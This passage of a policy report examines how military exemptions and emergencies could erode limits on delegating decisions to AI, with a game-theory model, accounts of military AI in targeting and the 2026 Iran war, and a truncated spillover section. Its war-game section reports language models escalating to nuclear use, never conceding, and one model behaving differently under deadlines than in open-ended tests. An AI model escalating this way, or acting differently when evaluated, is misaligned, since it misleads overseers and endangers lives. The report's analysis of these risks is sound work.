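In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known argument that emergency powers outlast the emergency. He held that the American government grows during a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but stays larger than it would have been otherwise. Officials and firms that gain from the new powers defend them, court rulings that upheld them become precedents, and the public gets used to them. In 1943, for instance, Congress made employers deduct income tax from wages to help pay for the Second World War, and employers still do this.

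Higgs drew mainly on one country, the United States, during the two world wars and the Depression. Big government has other causes too. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the largest states in Europe.

France provides stronger evidence that legal powers can outlast an emergency. It declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and extended it six times. Two days before the state of emergency ended in November 2017, a new law put milder versions of several emergency powers, such as searching homes and restricting suspects' movements, into ordinary law. These were due to expire at the end of 2020, but Parliament extended them and made them permanent in 2021.

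Other emergency powers have expired or been blocked. Ten European states derogated from the European Convention on Human Rights during the Covid-19 pandemic, and none of those derogations is still in force. After September 2001, American intelligence collected records of most domestic phone calls in bulk. An appeals court ruled the collection unlawful in May 2015, Congress ended it that year, and the legal provision used to justify it expired in March 2020. In 1952, the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of the steel mills during the Korean War.

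Emergency powers therefore do not always outlast the emergency. They seem most likely to survive when they help a few organisations a great deal and place little noticeable burden on everyone else. Wage and price controls affected every household, and Congress dropped them in 1953. Priority for defence orders mostly affects other customers of the same suppliers, and it has lasted more than 70 years. The cases here fit this pattern but are too few to establish it.

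### How an emergency could empty a limit on AI

Suppose a law requires a person to decide every asylum claim. War breaks out in a neighbouring country, half a million refugees arrive, and the interior minister lets software decide simple claims for six months. This exception would make the requirement meaningless only if the minister extended it to all claims, treated the backlog as a continuing emergency, and could renew it without much opposition, and if the ministry let its caseworkers go. A transit ban can end overnight, but the ministry would have to recruit and train new caseworkers before it could obey the law again. That delay would give the minister a good reason for another renewal.

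France has come closest to testing this with AI, although the occasion was a sporting event. A law of May 2023 allowed AI to analyse security-camera footage at the Paris Olympics and other large events until March 2025. Parliament then attached an extension to a bill on transport security, but in April 2025 the Constitutional Council struck out the extension because it had too little to do with the bill. The government sought the extension again in a bill on the 2030 Winter Olympics. Because the original law had an expiry date, the government had to seek renewal publicly.

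Expiry dates have been most effective where someone other than the user of the power had to renew it. Congress let parts of the Defense Production Act and the phone-records provision lapse, while presidents have themselves renewed the Groom Lake exemption for decades. Notice helped in Ukraine once prices became public. It helped Rice's whale less, because the committee announced its meeting only 15 days ahead and believed it had no discretion to refuse.

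Courts have been more willing to strike down a disproportionate measure than to deny that an emergency exists, so judicial review is most useful where the law limits what an emergency permits. The British detainees could rely on the words "strictly required" in the human rights convention. The national-security clause in the Endangered Species Act has no such wording, so challengers are left to argue that the secretary's finding was irrational or that the committee skipped required steps.

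## A model of how a military exemption weakens civilian limits

A military exemption can weaken civilian limits even if nobody widens it or declares an emergency. Once an army has handed much of its work to AI, its government may have more to gain from automating factories, ports and ministries too. A small model, made up for this report, shows when that happens. Its numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not measurements.

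### Two states and two kinds of delegation

Two rival states each decide how much military work (*m*) and civilian work (*c*) to delegate, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. An agreement requires both to keep *c* at 0 but exempts their armed forces, so each state can set *m* as it likes. A state's strength is

strength = *m* + *λc* + *μmc*

Here *λ* (lambda) is what civilian delegation adds to strength by itself, for example by raising tax revenue. In the last term, *μ* (mu) measures how the two kinds of delegation affect each other. It is positive if an automated army gets more out of an automated economy, say because its drone units need factories that can change a design overnight, and negative if each kind of delegation makes the other less useful.

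Each government weighs strength against other things:

payoff = *ac* + *v*(own strength − rival's strength) − *h*<sub>m</sub>*m* − *h*<sub>c</sub>*c*

- *a* is the everyday benefit of civilian delegation, such as cheaper services.
- *v* is how much the government values an advantage in strength over its rival.
- *h*<sub>m</sub> and *h*<sub>c</sub> are the harms of military and civilian delegation as the government sees them, including errors and the public's loss of influence.

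A state that breaks the civilian limit also pays a penalty, *p*.

In this model, only relative strength matters. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a similar assumption about AI arms races. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that slows down for safety becomes less secure if its rival does not slow down too.

### When the civilian limit holds

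Suppose a state that has kept the limit considers breaking it completely. It would gain *a* in everyday benefits and *λ* + *μm* in strength, and it would suffer the harm *h*<sub>c</sub> and the penalty *p*. The limit therefore holds if

*a* + *v*(*λ* + *μm*) ≤ *h*<sub>c</sub> + *p*

Partial breaches do not change this test, because the benefits and harms grow in proportion to *c* while the penalty stays the same.

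Let *a* = 1, *v* = 10, *λ* = 0.1, *μ* = 0.3, *h*<sub>m</sub> = 6, *h*<sub>c</sub> = 3 and *p* = 1. If the army delegates nothing, the left side is 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2 and the right side is 4, so the limit holds, and it would hold even without a penalty. If the army delegates everything, the left side rises to 1 + 10 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 5 while the right side stays at 4, so the limit breaks. The two sides are equal when the army delegates two-thirds of its work, and the limit breaks beyond that point.

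Both armies delegate everything because *v* exceeds *h*<sub>m</sub>. Whatever the rival does, a government gains at least 10 from full military delegation and loses 6. But when both governments do it, their strengths stay equal and the gains cancel out, so each ends up 6 worse off than if both had kept people in their armies.

The civilian sector then goes the same way. The table gives a state's payoff once both armies have delegated everything.

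| | Rival keeps the civilian limit | Rival breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps the limit | −6 | −10 |
| State breaks the limit | −5 | −9 |

Breaking the limit is better by 1 in both columns, so both states break it and each gets −9 instead of −6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did.

In this model, the holdout is the state's own army, and its delegation to AI decides the test for the civilian limit. Rivalry matters because it makes strength valuable, but the rival's choices are not part of the test.

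Deleting the exemption would prevent this only if the penalty for military delegation were at least 5, because a state that broke both the military and civilian limits while its rival kept them would gain 5 after the civilian penalty. Raising the civilian penalty from 1 to 2 would preserve the civilian limit with a smaller increase in penalties, but both states would still lose 6 from military delegation.

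### The safety-valve defence

The exemption adds *vμm* to the left side of the test. If *μ* is zero, an army can delegate everything without making the civilian limit harder to keep. The exemption weakens civilian limits only if military and civilian delegation reinforce each other, and with these numbers it breaks them only if *μ* exceeds 0.2.

This result assumes that *h*<sub>c</sub> stays fixed. Under the gradual disempowerment argument, a government may care less about its people once it no longer needs them as soldiers. If so, military delegation would lower *h*<sub>c</sub> and weaken the civilian limit even with *μ* at zero.

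If *μ* is negative, the exemption relieves pressure on the civilian limit. In a country short of recruits, for example, civilian delegation helps defence because automating warehouses frees workers for the army. If drones do the recruits' work, the army no longer needs those workers, and the government has one less reason to automate the warehouses. Competition for chips and electricity could have a similar effect, since an army that runs on AI loses capacity when banks use the same data centres.

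This is the safety-valve defence of the exemption. Suppose *λ* is 0.4 and *μ* is −0.3, with the other numbers unchanged. Without military delegation, the left side is 5 and the civilian limit breaks. Full military delegation lowers it to 2, and the limit holds. But each state then loses 6 from military delegation to avoid losing 3 in the civilian sector. The trade is worthwhile only for a government that puts the harm of military delegation below 3.

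Two papers give some reason to think that *μ* is positive. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, argue that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, favour armed forces that can draw on a strong industrial base, and that the benefits arrive late and partly through the wider economy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect AI to become a foundation of both economic and military power, because a country with enough advanced chips could run AI agents in place of a skilled workforce.

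Both works support a link between a country's AI industry and its military strength, which is not quite what *μ* measures. A country could build excellent AI and sell it to its army while still having people decide on loans and asylum claims. The sign of *μ* depends on whether automating such decisions benefits the army, and only evidence of spillover can settle that.

### How AI race models differ

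*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how many safety precautions to take, which slow it down. The team with the highest score, skill minus safety, wins. The fewer precautions the winner took, the more likely a disaster is. All the teams have the same level of "enmity" towards one another, ranging from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

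Suppose skill varies over the same range as safety, and no team knows its own skill or its rivals'. The formulas then give a 50 per cent chance of disaster for two fully hostile teams and 80 per cent for five. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the risk to zero. If two fully hostile teams each learn their own skill, or both learn everyone's, the risk rises to about 67 per cent, because a weak team knows it has to gamble and a leader knows when a rival is close behind.

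Enmity has much the same role as *v* in the two-state model, and in both models a competitor that restrains itself loses position. But the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model have only one activity to restrain, so the model cannot show what happens when an agreement binds one sector and exempts another.

In later models, countries can avoid a race if the shared danger is large enough. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries developing AI that can replace human thinking in most tasks, either at a normal pace or at a faster, riskier one. If either speeds up, both face the added risk. When the expected gain from speeding up exceeds the expected harm from that risk, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When the gain is smaller than the harm, each is content to go slowly as long as the other does, but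 they may have difficulty trusting each other.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, applied similar reasoning to a moratorium on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in nearly everything. They assumed that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. In their model, if states are equally advanced, fiercely hostile and fairly sure the technology is possible, a joint pause is stable when catastrophe is at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If catastrophe is more than about 8.9 times as bad, a state would pause even if its rival kept racing. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium, but anyone can check the algebra. The 15 per cent figure is harder to defend because it rests on surveys of experts who disagree widely.

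A blog post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler model. In that model, a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe is enough to make mutual restraint stable if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good.

These results assume that leaders fear a disaster that would destroy them too. Gradual disempowerment does not threaten leaders in the same way. A government may hardly count the public's loss of influence as a harm, and some rulers would welcome it. In the two-state model, *h*<sub>c</sub> is then low, and the civilian limit depends mostly on the penalty.

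### Where the penalty comes from

Courts and regulators can impose penalties within a country, but no authority above states can punish them for breaking a treaty. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett found that when many countries share a resource, treaties that no third party can enforce can achieve little beyond what those countries would do anyway. His *A Theory of International Co-operation* (1998) found that the number of countries that can sustain full cooperation depends on the problem, and ranges from fewer than three to as many as 200. A model with only two states is therefore a favourable case for cooperation.

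A treaty is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes how this can work for pollution. Members cut emissions more when a country joins and less when one leaves, so a country that leaves suffers from dirtier air.

The two states could do something similar by each keeping the civilian limit only as long as the other does. After their armies have delegated everything, a state that breaks the limit first gains 1 in that round but loses 3 in every later round, once its rival has followed. A state will therefore keep the limit if it weights each round at least a quarter as much as the one before. Abraham and colleagues also found that repeated play can sustain cooperation, but only if countries can detect a breach.

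A "round" here is the time a rival needs to notice and respond, so slow detection weakens the threat of retaliation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) accordingly evaluates AI agreements partly by how much a country would improve its chance of winning the race by defecting first.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, compared three treaties whose penalties differ greatly:

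- Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that exceeded its emissions limit had to make up the excess plus 30 per cent in the next period. But it also had to agree to its next limit, so it could demand a generous one and escape the penalty.
- Under WTO rules, the EU prepared tariffs on American goods, including Florida citrus fruit, after the United States imposed illegal steel tariffs in 2002. The United States lifted them in December 2003, before the EU's took effect.
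- The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, bans trade in ozone-depleting substances with countries outside it. Members had never needed to impose the ban, because the threat was enough.

Only the Kyoto Protocol relied on the offending state to punish itself. A treaty on AI delegation that did the same would have a *p* close to zero.

According to Barrett, a climate treaty has to attract members, make them comply and change their behaviour substantially, and improving on one of these usually makes another worse. A military exemption attracts members but, if *μ* is positive, also makes it harder for them to comply with the remaining civilian limits.

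### Carbon leakage and separate treaties

When only some countries limit their emissions, polluting industries may move to the others. Economists call this carbon leakage, and it can also loosen the limits on a treaty's members. After the United States refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, Canada and Japan worried about leakage. As Barrett recounts, they insisted on generous credit for carbon "sinks", such as forests, before they would ratify. By 2005 Canada's emissions were about 30 per cent above its target.

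Leakage is a real holdout effect, but it moves an activity to another country through trade, whereas a positive *μ* in the model makes the same activity spread from the army to civilian work at home. The nearest equivalent to leakage would be a company that transferred automated civilian work to a defence subsidiary and claimed the exemption for it.

Barrett's remedy for Kyoto lends some support to the safety valve argument. Kyoto covered all the main greenhouse gases and sectors in one agreement, so it could be enforced only as well as the gas or sector that was hardest to police. He recommended separate but linked agreements, each with its own means of enforcement. By the same reasoning, a civilian AI treaty might work better if it excluded armed forces, whose compliance is hard to verify.

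That works well only if the sectors can be separated. In 2007 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase out refrigerants called HCFCs more quickly. Making HCFCs also produces a powerful greenhouse gas that the protocol could not regulate directly, so the limits on HCFCs reduced that gas too. Barrett cites an estimate that this decision would help the climate about as much as the Kyoto Protocol was designed to.

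The link between military and civilian delegation could help in the same way. With a positive *μ*, a civilian limit that holds lowers a government's gain from full military delegation from 13 to 10. This doesn't change the government's decision if the harm is 6, because the gain is still larger. If the government put the harm at 12, the civilian limit would be enough to make it keep people in the army.

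### Misjudged rivals, unreliable AI and sufficient force

Governments act on what they believe about their rivals. Karl Mueller, a contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends more on leaders' expectations of AI than on what it can do. Suppose an advantage in strength is worth 5, but a frightened government acts as if it were worth 10. If the government acted on the true value, it would keep the people in its army and the civilian limit would hold, but at 10 it gives up both. Mueller advises the country in the lead not to oversell AI's military potential, but notes that companies have strong reasons to oversell it because the claims attract investment.

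More information about rivals may not reduce competition. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that states may compete less if they discover they are far apart, but harder if they discover they are close.

The model also assumes that military AI works. If errors and hacking reduced what full military delegation adds to strength from 1 to 0.4, the government would gain 4 from it and still lose 6, so the army would keep its people and not use the exemption. A state might also wait to delegate, as in the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where a state that is behind does not use a risky technology until it catches up, provided the rivals are only moderately hostile. But unreliable AI protects a civilian limit only if the army knows that it is unreliable. An army that overrates its systems will delegate anyway and end up weaker than it expected.

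The most damaging objection is that a state may need only enough force to deter an attack, however strong its rival is. James Fearon, writing in the same collection, points out that North Korea has 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He argues that even enormous economic growth from AI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

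If Fearon is right, *v* falls to nearly zero once a state is strong enough. Civilian delegation then brings only its everyday benefit of 1, which is less than its cost of 4, so the limit holds even when *μ* is positive. The exemption could even help protect the civilian limit, because a government whose automated army makes it strong enough has no military reason to automate anything else.

Hendrycks and colleagues are less confident that nuclear deterrence would survive. They suggest that AI might find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would expose a country to a disarming first strike. Fearon replies that the defender could add decoys and other ways of delivering a bomb, and that no attacker could test such a strike beforehand. He is persuasive about a deliberate attack, but a government that doubts its deterrent may still try to build up every kind of strength.

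The objection is also weaker for the many states without nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that AI could help an army take territory from them, much as drones helped Azerbaijan in Nagorno-Karabakh. Relative strength can still decide whether these states keep their land, so *v* may stay high, which would keep up the pressure on their civilian limits.

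## What armed forces and intelligence services now delegate to AI

Armed forces adopted chatbots for office work about three years after the public did, but the software that helped choose targets in the 2026 Iran war has no civilian equivalent. Most of the evidence is American because the United States publishes more about its military AI than other countries do, and much of it comes from officials whose job is to promote the technology.

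### Office work and software

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal where soldiers, civilian staff and contractors can use commercial AI models. By September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, and about 500,000 used generative AI nearly every day, according to an official quoted in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). Early in 2025 the department had only about 80,000 users. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports a higher count from another official presentation, which is hard to reconcile with the first. Both counts are of people who used the portal and don't measure how much work they delegated to AI.

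Staff had also used the portal to make 100,000 "agents", programs that carry out multi-step tasks. Some of the work is more sensitive than email. Officials have spoken proudly of using AI to write reports to Congress (Hale, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, 2026). In October the department announced a pilot in which AI will help manage the classification of military information (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, 2026). Congress relies on such reports to supervise the department, and classification determines what the public can learn about it. An official is still responsible for a report to Congress that AI writes, but the department could send it without anyone there having thought the subject through.

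### Intelligence analysis

The clearest case of full delegation is limited to standardised reports. In June 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, said the agency had begun sending out some that "no human hands" had helped to produce. Analysts still write its more complex assessments.

Palantir's Maven Smart System is the most widely used analytical tool. It grew out of a 2017 project to recognise objects in drone video, and now combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports for commanders. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps widened its access again in October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Maven now also supports logistics and budgeting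 (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*), so the number of users is a poor guide to how many people are choosing targets.

Maven's early object recognition was weak. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven was right about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Newer models may do much better, but the department has not published comparable figures.

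Ukraine used another Palantir product, MetaConstellation, to combine commercial satellite images with secret intelligence. Mishra and colleagues credit it with helping Ukrainian forces locate and strike Russian troops during the liberation of Kherson in 2022.

China's use is harder to judge. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations, and Reuters reported in 2025 that their system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. This does not show that Chinese commanders plan operations this way. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found 2,857 AI-related contract awards by the Chinese military in 2023 and 2024. The awards show broad demand, but a contract can be for a prototype that no unit ever uses.

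### Target selection

AI now helps with every step before a strike except approval: finding a possible target, identifying it, deciding how important it is, choosing a weapon and checking the law. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. According to Air Force Times, Anthropic's Claude model, running inside Maven, ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike.

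Targeting software can replace many people. A 2024 CSET study of the 18th Airborne Corps found that about 20 people using Maven could match the output of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison came from exercises rather than a war. It is directly relevant to the gradual disempowerment argument because far fewer people are in a position to notice a mistake or object to an order, even if the 20 keep every formal power of approval that the 2,000 had.

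Israel's army has used two systems in Gaza called Gospel, which suggests buildings to strike, and Lavender, whose role is disputed. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine*, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly checking that the target was male, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

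### Weapon control

Armed forces delegated some firing decisions long before modern AI. Since about 1980, American warships have carried Phalanx guns that can detect and shoot at incoming missiles by themselves once the crew switches on that mode. Israel's Harpy, a flying bomb from the 1990s, searches an area for enemy radars and dives into one. Both systems look for a narrow class of object with a distinctive signature, which is much easier than telling a soldier from a farmer.

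In Ukraine, the main use of AI in weapons is to guide drones over the last stretch of their flight. The pilot picks a target on a screen and delegates the steering to software, which keeps the drone heading towards the target even if jamming cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that this raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent.

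Russia may have gone further. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service reported that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. The service had examined captured drones, so its description of the hardware is probably sound. How often Russian units let the drone choose its targets is unknown, and Ukraine has an interest in making the threat look serious.

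### Orders to move faster

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth sent commanders an AI strategy for what the administration calls the Department of War (2026). He ranked the danger of moving too slowly above "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people want. He also ordered several practical changes:

- Suppliers should be able to deliver their newest models to the department within 30 days of public release.
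- A board would meet monthly and could waive any requirement that is not in a statute.
- Exercises that made no meaningful use of AI would face a review of their funding.
- Seven flagship projects would report progress every month. One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

Hegseth offered no evidence for ranking the risks in this order. The ranking is reasonable for a program that drafts memos, because a bad draft does little harm and someone can correct it. It is much harder to defend for strikes, but the strategy does not distinguish between the two.

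President Trump followed on 5 June with a memorandum for all national-security agencies, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Its four "pillars" are adopting AI quickly, adapting commercial models, assuring that they are reliable and controllable, and holding commanders accountable. It also orders an update of Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing speed. That description is fair, although Trump also ordered standard methods for testing AI.

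Reliability and accountability do not require a person to take part in the task. NSPM-11 defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system, which an officer can do after the system has acted. A commander can likewise be accountable for thousands of decisions that software made.

The department also no longer publicly identifies some of the people in charge. In November 2026 its AI office, newly renamed the Super Intelligence Office, listed only its two most senior officials on its website, and spokespersons would not confirm who ran Maven (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

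Hegseth's most ambitious plan, an Autonomous Warfare Command, is still a proposal. He put it forward on 30 September to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the planners intend to send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have a first working version by 1 October 2027. The new command needs legislation, but the planners wrote that Hegseth could delegate powers he already has if Congress did not act. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned systems. Many such systems have a human pilot on the ground, so the command could carry out this mission without letting software decide when to fire.

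### AI in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Claude was still part of Maven, because the department had six months to phase it out.

American officials have confirmed that AI helped to select targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" for this and that people approved the strikes, according to Particle News' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. How much AI helped is less certain. Air Force Times writes that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates on the first day, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets. Neither figure shows how many of the targets were new.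 Intelligence staff had spent years compiling lists for a possible war, so the software may often have been sorting targets that people had already found.

### The strike on the Minab school

On the first day of the war, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children, though counts vary. A preliminary military inquiry found the United States responsible, The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March. The school building had once belonged to the Iranian base next door. A fence had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016, according to Defense One (2026), but officers at US Central Command prepared the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

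News organisations broadly agree on that account, and everything in it could have happened without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had misplaced another building on the map and the databases they checked did not show the embassy's new address. Nobody has published evidence that an AI system selected the Minab school by itself or mistook it for a barracks in a photograph.

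The dispute is about whether AI made people less likely to catch the error. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the people who had built the target lists. Officials likewise told The New York Times that it was "human error," whatever the inquiry found about software. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, describes a missed note from an analyst who had noticed changes at the site years earlier, and computer systems that did not share information. On this account, better software might have prevented the strike on the school.

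Defense One's commentary argues that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can check it. An unreleased Pentagon review of a strike on an Iranian school gives this view some support. Bloomberg reported in September that the review found that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed to the strike. Erfan (2026) relays the report in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, though the headline names only AI as a cause. Members of Congress had demanded the findings in July, according to Stewart and Ali (2026) in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

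Overreliance on AI is plausible. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, and even with many teams working at once, few targets can have had a fresh check. But planners may have verified many of them before the war, and the Minab data had been wrong for about a decade without anyone correcting it. To establish what part AI played, the department would have to publish who reviewed the Minab target, for how long, and what Maven showed them. The staff cuts may prove as important as the software, because checks also stop when nobody is left to do them.

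### What experiments show about human approval

An officer's approval is a weak safeguard if the officer nearly always agrees with the machine. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. The opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is good, is called algorithm aversion.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some then received advice, attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer. The advice was sometimes wrong, so the researchers could distinguish sensible trust from blind trust.

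People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty and how the AI system was described also affected how readily people switched.

The participants were members of the public with no commander to answer to and no lives at stake, so the experiment cannot predict how often a targeting officer would approve a mistake. The results still suggest that a short training course might move officers from mild suspicion to overconfidence, and the Pentagon has introduced more than a million people to these tools in under a year.

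During combat in Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Investigators found that the system had misclassified aircraft as missiles and that crews had been trained to trust it.

### Language models in war games

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had language models lead nuclear-armed states in simulated crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed its opponent, announced an intended action and then chose its actual action, which could be different. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and accidents sometimes made an action more severe than the model had chosen.

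At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model ever surrendered or made a lasting concession, though all-out nuclear war was rare. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and tended to lose them, but it escalated sharply when a game had a deadline. A military that tested it only in open-ended games would have greatly underestimated how far it would escalate under a deadline.

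*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) reports earlier games in which five older models each ran eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. All five models also escalated at times, in ways that were hard to predict.

Payne's games had no human teams, so they cannot show that models are more warlike than people. Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), giving 214 national-security experts and simulated teams the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts on strategy but could be more aggressive and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario.

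All three studies gave the models decisions that no government has publicly given them. In a real headquarters, a model is more likely to list options for an officer. The games are still relevant there, because a model that never suggests a concession limits the options put before the officer, even though the officer makes the decision. The games provide little evidence about narrow targeting software, which does not reason about an enemy's intentions.

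### What slows armed forces down

In NSPM-11, Trump acknowledged that the military is behind, telling defence and intelligence chiefs to close "the capability gap" between the AI available to the public and the AI available to their staff. ChatGPT was released to the public in November 2022 but reached GenAI.mil only on 31 August 2026 (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*), after months of security testing. Hegseth's target for making new models available is 30 days.

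Buying is also slow. Nine years after Project Maven began, the deputy defense secretary was still ordering officials to make its successor a permanent programme with a regular place in the budget. Secrecy adds delay. In September, Mazol said the department still had to extend GenAI.mil's most advanced models to its secret and top-secret networks. The department cannot train a model on classified data in an ordinary commercial data centre, so it is asking Congress to pay for secure ones.

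Testing rules slow adoption less than they might appear to. Congress told the department to design a standard way to assess its AI models, but Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) note in *The NDAA* that the method is not due until June 2027 and assessments of major systems are not due until January 2028. By then GenAI.mil will have run for two years. The definition of a major system also excludes any with fewer than 500 users a year, which could leave out a powerful tool used by a small targeting team.

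Engineers judge weapons and nuclear plants against fixed limits on acceptable risk, many of which date from the Cold War. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI developers have replaced these limits with vaguer tests of their own, and that general-purpose models would not meet the established limits. If they are right, enforcing the existing rules would hold back much military AI without any new law.

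Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, surveyed senior officers at American war colleges and found that many distrusted AI-enabled weapons but supported adopting them anyway, partly to keep up with rivals. A 2024 CSET review of 59 Chinese journal articles also found widespread concern that military AI would be unreliable, easy to deceive and short of good data.

### Compared with civilian firms

The American military has roughly caught up with civilian employers in using AI for office work. Its 500,000 heavy users are about 17 per cent of its personnel. The polling company Gallup found that 12 per cent of American employees used AI daily at work in late 2025, nine months before the military figure. Civilians delegate more to AI in some decisions that put lives at risk. Waymo's taxis carry passengers through American cities without a driver, while most attack drones in Ukraine still have a pilot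 who picks the target.

Armed forces have taken delegation to AI furthest in target selection. Unlike a bank customer whose account is frozen after software flags a suspicious payment, a person on a target list cannot appeal and does not know that the list exists.

The American figures do not show that exemptions cause this speed. The United States has no general civilian law limiting AI delegation, so its armed forces have little to be exempt from. Hegseth's orders and the Iran war better explain the recent surge. Europe would be a better test, because the AI Act will bind hospitals and border agencies but not armies. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025, but European governments publish too little about their own forces' use of AI for that test to be possible.

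## How military adoption spreads automation to civilian industries

Military adoption of a technology can lead civilian industries to adopt it too, an effect known as spillover. Armed forces can contribute to this by paying for early versions, passing requirements down to suppliers, setting technical standards and training people who later take civilian jobs. Officials may also cite military use as proof of safety. Each of these can encourage civilian delegation even if *μ*, the term for how strongly military and civilian delegation reinforce each other, is zero.

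Spillover from the military to civilian industry is much older than computers. In the nineteenth century, American factories began using specialised machine tools to make large numbers of identical parts with much less labour. Trebat argues that the US War Department did more than anyone else to start this change and spread the know-how to other manufacturers.

### Purchases: early integrated circuits

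An integrated circuit combines many electronic components on one piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first working one in 1958. He had no government funding, but he knew that the armed forces wanted smaller electronics.

Private buyers were sceptical of integrated circuits. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a history of the government's role in the semiconductor industry, recounts that IBM, then the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company, decided against using them in its new 360 series of computers. NASA took the risk in 1962, when it chose integrated circuits for the computer that would guide the Apollo spacecraft, and the Air Force did the same soon afterwards for its Minuteman II missile.

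| Year | US integrated circuits shipped to the government ($ million) | Shipped to all other buyers ($ million) | Government share |
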